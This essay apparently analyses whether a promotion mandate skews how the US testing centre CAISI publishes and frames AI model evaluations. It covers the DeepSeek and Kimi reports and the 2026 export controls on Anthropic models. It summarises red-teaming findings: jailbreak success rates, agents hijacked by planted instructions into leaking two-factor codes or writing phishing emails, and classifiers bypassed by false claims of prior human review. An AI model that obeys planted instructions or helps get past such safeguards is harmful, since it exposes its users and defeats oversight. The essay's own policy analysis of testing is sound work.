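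Open weights explain part of the imbalance. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers without using Z.ai's service, so it had no relationship with Z.ai to protect. But open weights explain the reports on Chinese models better than they explain the lack of reports on American ones, because CAISI can also test the public versions of American models. In the same report, it measured the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the versions ordinary customers get, though it didn't give either model its own report.

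OpenAI's gpt-oss is an American model with open weights, so CAISI's treatment of it should help separate the mandate's influence from the need for access. CAISI used it only as a comparison for DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking. But CAISI still wanted access to OpenAI's unreleased models, so it had a reason to be careful with OpenAI regardless of the mandate. Staff may also have thought gpt-oss less important, since it scored below Kimi K2 Thinking on seven of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's report on that model.

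Confidentiality could explain much of this if the renegotiated agreements are stricter than those of 2024, but the GLM-5.2 report suggests that they don't ban all publication. In that report, CAISI published scores for a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have tested without Anthropic's help. That version earned 57% of the available marks for writing software exploits, and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. Developers may be happier for CAISI to publish a score showing how capable their model is than a description of how to break it.

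The text of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not name the American models in its main comparisons. The most capable of them completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while Kimi K3 completed 17. The testers had again disabled safeguards that protect the public versions. Even so, a figure like this would be significant in a report about an American model. CAISI has the data for such a report and can evidently publish some of it, so American models are missing from the record largely because of a choice about which models to write reports on.

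Security is a good reason to withhold some findings, with or without a promotion mandate. In 2024 the British institute, which never acquired a promotional duty, withheld its biology results for both Claude and o1, while the American institute published its own. But security explains CAISI's later choices less well. Waiting to publish a flaw in a closed model makes sense because the developer can fix it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. CAISI still announced that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, never refused to help develop exploits, which tells criminals which model to download. If CAISI was willing to publish that, security alone can't justify its total silence about American models, especially after their developers have had time to fix the flaws.

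A few tests may have gone unpublished for good reason. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government had it taken offline in 2026. Officials could reasonably have feared that publishing the results would help attackers, but they could also have feared embarrassment, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason applied.

The best defense of the imbalance is that Chinese models need testing more. Just Security points out that American developers publish extensive documentation of their own tests and argues that Chinese developers don't. A small office may learn more by testing models that nobody else has examined closely. The American developers' documentation is not independent, but the British institute also examines American models.

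UK AISI's record was lopsided in the other direction. Just Security notes that it published only on American systems until 2026 and that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a stand-alone assessment from it. UK AISI also publishes selectively. In an early account of its work, it reported that it had released results for four large language models and had carried out several tests before release, but by November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models. Some of its later findings appeared in developers' system cards, where the developer decides what to include. A testing body can therefore have a lopsided record and many unpublished results without a promotion mandate. The difference is that UK AISI kept publishing about the companies whose cooperation it depended on.

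The Action Plan and the duty to assess adversaries are enough to explain why CAISI wrote about Chinese models. Its silence about American models more likely comes from dependence on access and decisions by senior officials, because both could affect publication before June 2025, and the promotional duty could not. The promotional duty may have helped the silence continue, but with so few reports, it is hard to say more.

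### How to read silence

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only five reports, covering seven models, so more than 30 of the evaluations had probably produced nothing for the public to read. The right conclusion to draw depends on why those results are missing.

Suppose a tester examines 100 models, 20 of which have a serious flaw. Its tests are conclusive 70% of the time, whether or not a model has the flaw. The tester therefore confirms the flaw in 14 models, clears 56 sound ones, and can't reach a conclusion about the other 30, of which 6 are flawed and 24 are sound.

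If the tester publishes every clear answer, it publishes nothing about those 30 models. Six of the 30 have a flaw, which is 20%, the same rate as for models in general. So when an honest tester publishes no result for a model, readers learn nothing about whether that model has a flaw.

If the testing body publishes only the clean results, the 14 models with confirmed flaws join the 30 inconclusive ones, so 44 models have no report and 20 of them are flawed. A reader who understands the policy should think that a model without a report has about a 45% chance of a serious flaw. A reader who doesn't know about the policy will assume the test was inconclusive and stay at 20%. That reader underestimates the risk by more than half, even though every published report is true.

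Secrecy makes the policy harder to notice. If the tester also withholds half of its 56 clean results for security reasons, another 28 sound models have no report. That brings the total without a report to 72, of which 20 are flawed, so the correct estimate of the chance that an unreported model is flawed falls to about 28%.

| What the tester publishes | Models without a report | Flawed ones among them | Chance of a flaw |
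| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every clear result | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Clean results only | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| A random half of all clear results, for security | 65 | 13 | 20% |
| A random half of the clean results only | 72 | 20 | 28% |
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Without security restrictions, a model with no published report has a 20% chance of being flawed if the tester is honest and a 45% chance if the tester is selective. With the restrictions, the chances are 20% and 28%. Anyone who later checked which unreported models were flawed would therefore need many more cases to tell the two testers apart. Officials would also have a respectable explanation for any individual missing report. Secrecy thus makes selective publication harder to detect, even if the people who impose it have no interest in helping the industry.

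The reasoning comes from the economics of voluntary disclosure. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost. The seller with the best product shows proof. Buyers then assume that the remaining products are worse, which gives the seller with the next-best product a reason to show proof too. This continues until only the seller with the worst product stays quiet. The same thing happens in the illustration if every test gives a clear result. All 80 sound models get a clean report, so any model without a published one is certain to have a flaw.

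Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why silence often means less than that. If buyers aren't sure that a seller has any information, a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no information. In the illustration, the inconclusive tests make this possible, and each clean result withheld for security makes it easier.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The tester must be unable to publish anything false. Readers must know roughly how often it tests models and how often the tests work, know which results it would prefer to hide, and think the problem through. A congressional aide who follows CAISI might manage this, but a hospital choosing a chatbot probably won't know that the government has tested it. The theory was also built for sellers, whose motives are obvious, while a government office may have several motives.

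The American institute published a bad result for Claude in 2024, so it was not publishing only clean results then. Since June 2025, CAISI has published no stand-alone report, good or bad, on an American model, which matches the last row of the table. The lack of a report on a particular American model is therefore not evidence against that model. Readers are less likely to be misled than if CAISI had published only good results, but they also learn much less.

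A promotion mandate can do harm even if the tester hides nothing. Suppose the tester publishes every clear result, but 30% of tests give no clear result, whether the model is flawed or sound. Readers know about the tester's promotional duty and think there is an even chance that it suppresses bad results. They therefore expect a flawed model to go without a report 65% of the time, which is the average of 100% under a selective tester and 30% under an honest one. They expect a sound model to go without one 30% of the time. When they see no report, they should raise their estimate of a flaw from 20% to about 35%. The true figure is still 20%, so developers of sound models face too much suspicion even though the tester suppressed nothing, and people who rely on the tests trust them less than they should.

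## How the wording of a finding can change its effect

After officials decide to publish a result, they still have to frame it by choosing its comparisons, headline, emphasis and caveats. Two officials can frame the same measurements very differently without either writing anything false.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro can be worded to make the model sound either close to the frontier or far behind it. According to NIST, CAISI scored every model on a single scale of ability, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. CAISI summarized the result as a lag of about eight months behind the frontier, which makes V4 Pro sound like a close rival. But every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times V4 Pro's odds (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Saying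 that V4 Pro has a twelfth of GPT-5.5's odds makes it sound outclassed. An official selling American AI abroad would probably prefer that wording, while one asking Congress for money to stay ahead of China might prefer the eight-month figure.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

The best case for studying framing is CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of three earlier DeepSeek models, because the Commerce Department promoted it heavily and outsiders argued about it. CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded files rather than through the company's online service.

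Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, while GPT-5 scored 74%. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where V3.1 scored 55% and the better American models scored 63% to 67%.

DeepSeek did worse on security. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads while working, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the planted instructions. In one of these tests, R1 tried to send the user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for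 American models. All of this happened in a simulated environment.

Most of these gaps are large enough that no reasonable wording would hide them. But NIST chose how to describe the results in its announcement, and other accurate descriptions would have left readers with a different impression.

| Choice | What NIST announced | Another accurate description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark | V3.1 beat gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on six of eight benchmarks in a table CAISI published that December |
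| Threshold for "lagging" | DeepSeek lags in performance | DeepSeek is far behind in software and cyber tasks, but closer on general knowledge |
| Ratio or rate | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives | V3.1 echoed them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models |
| Order | DeepSeek lags in adoption (first sentence); its downloads rose nearly 1,000% (last finding) | Downloads rose nearly 1,000%, and V3.1 drew about 25% more queries on one popular service in four weeks than an American open-weight model did in its first month |
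| Caveat | A jailbreak worked on 94% of requests, against 8% | The same, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards anyway |

The American side of the comparison also changed from one finding to the next. NIST used the best American model for performance, a single "reference model" for cost, "frontier" models for hijacking and "reference models" for jailbreaks. Each choice can be defended, but no single American model on sale has all the reported advantages. GPT-5 performed strongly, for example, but the model that cost 35% less than V3.1 was GPT-5 mini.

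At least one of CAISI's choices helped DeepSeek. CAISI used the company's most secure model for its headline security figures, which made the gaps look smaller than they would have with a weaker one. An official determined to make DeepSeek look bad could have led with the results for V3.1. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, hijacked V3.1 agents wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model wrote none.

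### From the technical report to the press statement

CAISI's technical report is 69 pages long, and most people who heard about the evaluation probably did so through the press statement or news stories about it. The statement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in its second paragraph. This matters because CAISI's staff wrote the report, while the secretary speaks for the host department, the ministry or agency that a testing body belongs to.

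The staff wrote that growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick said the report "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." He dropped the "may" and extended a finding about one Chinese company to all foreign AI, although CAISI had tested no French or Canadian model. He also announced that "American AI dominates" and promised that his department would ensure continued American leadership.

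Some of the coverage then attributed the secretary's language to the testers. MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication, ran a headline saying CAISI had found that American AI dominates. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) changed "almost every benchmark" to every benchmark. MeriTalk also made an error in DeepSeek's favor, changing "35% less" for the American model to 35% more for DeepSeek. If GPT-5 mini costs 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54% more than GPT-5 mini.

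People repeatedly dropped qualifications when they cited the findings. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2026 that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than American ones. That sentence omitted that the figure came from simulations with a model more than a year old. In August, a writer in Just Security said that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. The figure resembles CAISI's 2025 results for requests that included a jailbreak, but the article doesn't mention jailbreaks, so a reader would assume that the model complies without one.

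Legislators used the evaluation too. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited NIST's press statement instead of the technical report in a footnote to his letter supporting the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI. A staff member who follows that footnote will read Lutnick's interpretation before any of the scores.

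The promotion mandate may not be to blame for all this. When the US Department of Commerce created CAISI, Lutnick did say it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and his statement on DeepSeek did both. But promoting American business was the Commerce Department's job long before CAISI existed, and a secretary can praise American products whatever a testing center's mission is. The White House had also asked for evaluations of Chinese models in its AI Action Plan, and Lutnick began his statement by thanking the president for the plan.

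CAISI's later reports are better evidence, because their tone changed while the mandate stayed the same. The May 2026 announcement on V4 Pro has no statement from the secretary, and one of its three key findings is that V4 Pro is more cost efficient than similar models. CAISI again compared costs with a small American model, but this time it explained its choice. It ruled out American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that developers bill for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On individual benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. So comparing a Chinese model with a small American one doesn't guarantee that the American one looks cheaper.

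By July, the wording was even more careful. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote that the model "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. NIST repeated that caveat word for word in its summary, so people who read only the summary would still see it. If the promotion mandate alone produced triumphant announcements, these reports should have had them too. The secretary's involvement explains the difference better, though the mandate may have made it harder for CAISI's staff to object in 2025.

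### The argument over the comparisons

The harshest critic of the DeepSeek evaluation was Eric Hartford, who develops AI models without the usual restrictions. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford (2025) called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science." His best point is that DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China, but a model downloaded and run on the user's own computer doesn't. The announcement warned of national security risks and counted downloads without separating the two. Hartford also stressed that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in the models, and the announcement doesn't claim that it had.

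He was less convincing when he concluded that downloaded models are harmless because they "do what you tell them to do." The hijacking tests were about agents that follow someone else's instructions. A hijacked agent can send out its user's passwords from the user's own machine, even if no Chinese server is involved.

Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, which tend to have weaker safeguards than closed ones. The study did include gpt-oss, contrary to what he suggested, but he was right that Meta's Llama and France's Mistral were missing. Including them would have helped readers judge whether the weaknesses came from DeepSeek's work or were common among open models. The announcement named gpt-oss only once, in the list of models, and gave no separate result for it. Hartford also objected that CAISI had tested for Chinese bias but not for American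 bias. CAISI's mission includes looking for malign foreign influence, so on this point the mission determined what the staff measured before anyone wrote the announcement.

Hartford claimed that CAISI had given no method for its cost comparison. But Daily Security Review notes that CAISI explained in its report why it paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged that the costs were not directly comparable. The announcement omitted this caveat and put the finding under a heading about DeepSeek models and "comparable" American models in general.

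Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who write about open models, had a narrower objection. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025), they found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to the company's own on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks but far off on SWE-bench Verified. This could have been serious, because software was one of the two areas where NIST said DeepSeek was furthest behind, but CAISI's scores were low for the American models too. DeepSeek had reported 66% for V3.1 and OpenAI about 75% for GPT-5, a gap of 9 points, and CAISI measured a gap of 8 to 12 points between V3.1 and the better American models. The comparison therefore still holds, but a reader who set CAISI's score for V3.1 beside OpenAI's own score for GPT-5 would see a gap of 20 points. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI noted such differences in its report and attributed them partly to the tools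 and token budgets that testers give a model. The announcement left this out, whereas in 2026 CAISI put a similar warning directly under its table of V4 Pro's scores.

People who defended the evaluation mostly pointed to the security results. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm, told Axios that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models, which were easier to subvert and "spreading fast." He has the stronger argument on subversion. A twelvefold difference in hijacking, or 94% against 8% on jailbreaks, is too large to come from wording, and Hartford himself accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak. Hartford attributed this to the company spending less on safety training, but the weakness affects customers who choose the model whatever its cause.

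### How the same office wrote about American models

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, also found that jailbreaks and hijacking worked on an American model, but wrote up the results very differently.

When the American and British institutes reported in November 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was vulnerable to public jailbreaks, they called their findings preliminary and added that the weakness was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Readers learned that Claude had a problem common among AI systems. In its 2025 announcement on DeepSeek, NIST said the problem was much worse in DeepSeek's models than in American ones. Both statements could be true, since American developers had nearly a year between the two reports to improve their safeguards. But the institutes could have led with how badly Claude had done, and NIST could have observed that jailbreaks were a problem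 for the whole industry.

In January 2025 NIST described a hijacking test in which the American institute, working with red-teamers from its British counterpart, attacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, designed for that model, worked 81% of the time. NIST presented the result as a reason for evaluators to tailor their attacks to the system they are testing. A headline writer could just as accurately have reported that an American agent obeyed attackers four times out of five.

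A hijacking score depends heavily on the choice of attack. An agent that resists familiar attacks can fail badly against new ones, so a ratio such as "12 times" applies only to the attacks the testers used.

The promotional duty can't have caused the gentler treatment of Claude, because the duty came later. The staff may have been protecting their relationship with Anthropic. They may also have been writing for other researchers, who care more about methods than about which company looks worse. No stand-alone report on an American model has appeared since then, so there is no later example to compare with these two.

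### What happens when readers know the tester is lenient

A reader who knows that a tester leans toward industry can discount what it says. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, shows that a sender can still influence such a reader, even one who reasons perfectly. The sender does this without lying, by choosing in advance a rule for turning facts into messages, which the reader knows. In the paper's example, a judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. By choosing how to investigate, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted.

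The same reasoning works for a tester that labels models "acceptable". Suppose 60 of 100 models are safe, and buyers want to be at least 80% sure that a model is safe before buying it. Without a test they are only 60% sure, so they buy nothing. A strict tester passes only the 60 safe models, and buyers buy all of them. A tester that wants more sales can also pass 15 of the 40 unsafe models. It then calls 75 models acceptable, of which 60, or exactly 80%, are safe, so buyers who know the rule still buy.

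| Share of unsafe models passed | Models called acceptable | Chance that an acceptable model is safe | Models bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 37.5% | 75 | 80% | 75 |
| 50% | 80 | 75% | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 60% | 0 |

The lenient test leads to 15 more sales than the strict one, and all 15 are of unsafe models. If a purchase is only just worthwhile when a model has an 80% chance of being safe, buyers gain nothing on average from the lenient test compared with having no test. But the tester can't be more lenient, because if it passes half of the unsafe models, fewer than 80% of the models it passes are safe and buyers ignore the label. Skeptical buyers therefore limit how lenient a tester can be, although they don't make it strict.

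This assumes that buyers know the rule and that the tester sticks to it. If buyers wrongly believe that the tester is strict, it can pass all 100 models and they will buy every one, at least until the failures become obvious. If they wrongly believe that a strict tester passes half of the unsafe models, they will buy none, even though every model it passes is safe. Buyers are more likely to make the second mistake about a tester with a promotion mandate, because they can see the mandate in its mission but not how its staff handle close calls.

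CAISI does not certify models as acceptable, so the example fits its work only loosely. But words such as "comparable", "lags" and "mixed" depend on thresholds that readers rarely know. CAISI's written rule for choosing a cost comparison in 2026 was valuable because it let readers see what "similar" meant and disagree with that definition.

### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on whether conclusions follow sponsorship comes from medical research. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Their conclusions were also 17% less likely to agree with their own results, a finding specifically about framing.

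The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the pattern. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients randomly, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The choice of comparison may be part of the explanation. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues examined head-to-head trials of newer schizophrenia drugs and found that the overall result favored the sponsor's drug in 90% of the sponsored trials. Rival companies had sponsored trials of the same pairs of drugs, so these results couldn't all have been right.

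The evidence from drug trials applies only partly to a government tester. A drug company makes money when its trial succeeds, while CAISI's staff earn the same salary whether an American model does well or badly. Companies may also choose to fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives cleaner evidence about the effect of who pays the auditor. The comparison with drug trials is strongest for reports like the DeepSeek evaluation, in which a government compares its own country's products with a rival's. It is weaker for a safety report on a single American model, which may not involve a competitor.

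In a randomized experiment published in 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested whether wording changes what readers believe. They took abstracts that made cancer treatments sound encouraging even though the trials had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome. They then rewrote each abstract to remove this spin but kept the results. Of 300 clinicians, half read a version with spin and half a version without. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 on average and the second at 2.9. The difference of 0.7 points is modest, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small.

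These clinicians were better prepared than most of CAISI's audience, because many had run trials themselves and they had the numbers in front of them. A legislative aide who sees only a headline may be easier to sway. But the clinicians saw no criticism of the abstract, while anyone following the DeepSeek story could find critics within days.

The clinicians who read the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. That is encouraging for a tester that publishes its full report alongside the press statement, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. Hartford, like Lambert and Brand, could check the comparisons because the scores and the list of models were available. If the department had released only Lutnick's statement, they would have had little to check.

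## What a finding can do when the tester cannot block a release

How CAISI words a finding, or whether it publishes one at all, matters only if somebody would have acted on it. This suggests a simple argument that the promotion mandate is harmless:

1. A conflict between promoting an industry and policing it does harm when the body with both duties has to decide something.
2. A testing body without enforcement power decides nothing, because the developer chooses whether to release the model.
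3. So a promotion mandate has nothing to corrupt.

The Atomic Energy Commission fits the first premise well, since it could grant a license that it should have refused. The second premise has some support from people who want much stronger oversight. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called testing "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous models or take unsafe products off the market. The group wanted Parliament to give the UK's AI testing institute that power, so it was not defending promotional testers. But if tests without that power are meaningless, it is hard to see how a slanted one could do harm.

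The first premise is too narrow, though. A house surveyor can't stop a sale, but a buyer would still want to know if the surveyor also worked for the seller. The argument works only if nobody relies on the testers' findings to make a decision, and that depends on who receives them.

### Developers who fix what testers find

Developers often hear about a flaw before anyone else. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards OpenAI built to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the automated monitors that watch for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. The institute would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and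 the institute would try again.

The institute's testing continued through the release of both products that summer and led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining the classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous content. For example, the institute found configurations that let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI fixed them.

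CEPA, a think tank, later wrote that these flaws would have let users develop biological weapons and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. OpenAI claimed less, writing that it had triaged the reports and that some had led to each kind of fix. The testers also had advantages that a real attacker wouldn't have, including an exemption from OpenAI's account bans.

CAISI did similar work in July 2025, a month after it got its promotional duty. Its staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent and found two new flaws when they attacked the released version. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with agent hijacking to produce an attack that worked about half the time. It would have let someone control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged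 in. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. The promotion mandate evidently did not stop CAISI's staff from looking hard for weaknesses in a leading American product.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Another of their attacks disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against that whole class of attack. Anthropic didn't say which institute made either discovery, so we can't tell from its account whether the American testers, who had the promotional duty by then, were gentler than the British ones.

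When a tester reports a flaw privately, the developer can fix it and leave a similar one open, and a tester without enforcement power can't insist on another round of testing. In 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reports. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and OpenAI mitigated those specific attacks before release.

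CAISI's results can also reach the public through a developer's system card, even when CAISI publishes nothing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, has separate sections on the cyber tests by CAISI and UK AISI.

It is hard to say how much safer all this has made the models, because developers also fix what private testers report. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had two outside groups spend two weeks attacking it with hidden instructions. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed its safeguards before launch. Such groups might have made some of UK AISI's discoveries anyway. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. This suggests that the best safeguards are improving, but it doesn't show how much government testers contributed.

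Still, the fixes show that testers have leverage besides publication. A promotion mandate gives staff little reason to go easy in this work, since finding flaws helps the developer, but the mandate would conflict more with testing if the remedy took much longer. A developer may be able to patch a flaw in a day, while a finding that its safeguards aren't good enough for launch could delay the release by months. None of these accounts describes a developer delaying a release because a government tester advised it to.

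### Officials who can restrict a model

CAISI can't restrict a model, but the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, controls exports. In June 2026 the department used that power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense.

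| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | The department lets selected US organizations use Mythos again; OpenAI, at the government's request, limits GPT-5.6 to a small group |
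| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable |

The finding that set this off came from Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass and told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought it up on a call with White House officials about another subject, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials over the next day, The Decoder reports. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official likewise attributed the Commerce Department's decision to another company's claim. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that officials first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused, according to Fortune (2026).

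The department's letter required a license before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

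Anthropic also thought the flaw was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Neither was a disinterested judge, since Anthropic had a product to defend and had asked Moussouris to do the review.

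Government testers had examined Fable before the restrictions, but their tests didn't prevent them. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome and describes a contest among people close to the president. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

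CAISI may have mattered more at the end. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong," according to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5," in a post quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The department presumably needed someone to do the analysis, and CAISI was its own office with the right skills.

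But the order of events doesn't show that CAISI's view persuaded anyone. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff were pressing the Commerce Department to help restore access, which could have been enough. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls lists promises from Anthropic, but none of those quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* involves passing a test. The company was to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

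CAISI's verdict also shows how a favorable finding can spread without its evidence. News outlets such as Cybersecurity Dive took the words "extraordinarily strong" from Anthropic, without any CAISI scores or caveats. People worried about the promotion mandate could suspect that CAISI had been generous to an American product, but the British institute, which has no such mandate, hadn't found a universal jailbreak either, at least by Anthropic's account. CAISI's staff were also apparently not just telling Lutnick, their superior, what he wanted to hear, since he had just restricted the model and calling its safeguards strong would be an odd way to justify that. It is not known whether they gave that opinion before he had decided to back down.

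The White House handled GPT-5.6 more gently. According to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Lutnick wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve it before a wider release. A source told Gold (2026) that the administration and OpenAI both considered the model about as capable as Mythos (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer."

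OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) acknowledges. It was only a request, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's models away from their users. Altman was willing to accept extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. If officials did wait for agencies to finish their tests, those tests helped determine when the public could use the model. However, Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay the model and then approve it.

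The June restrictions count against confident claims on both sides. If a softened CAISI finding could easily keep a dangerous American model on the market, CAISI's findings should have some influence on the officials who restrict models. In June those officials, whose department's main job is promoting American business, acted severely on a report from Amazon. They may not have needed that report, since Gizmodo relays a *Washington Post* story that officials were considering action against Mythos well before Fable came out.

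But the restrictions also weaken the argument that a tester without power has nothing to corrupt. A single technical claim was enough to take two leading models offline within about a day. If officials had relied on CAISI to judge whether the claim was serious, a slanted answer could have left a dangerous model in use or taken a safe one away from everybody. Transformer expects CAISI to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House is developing, although other agencies are competing for control of federal testing. The more officials depend on CAISI, the weaker the second premise becomes, even if CAISI never gets legal power.

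British officials may already depend on their testers more. Transformer reports that the British institute works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings into regulation, but doesn't name a decision that those findings changed. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute praised the testers' technical ability but described them as disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Both accounts could be right, since regulators may read a finding and still have no power to stop a model's release.

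### Buyers, legislators, courts and the public

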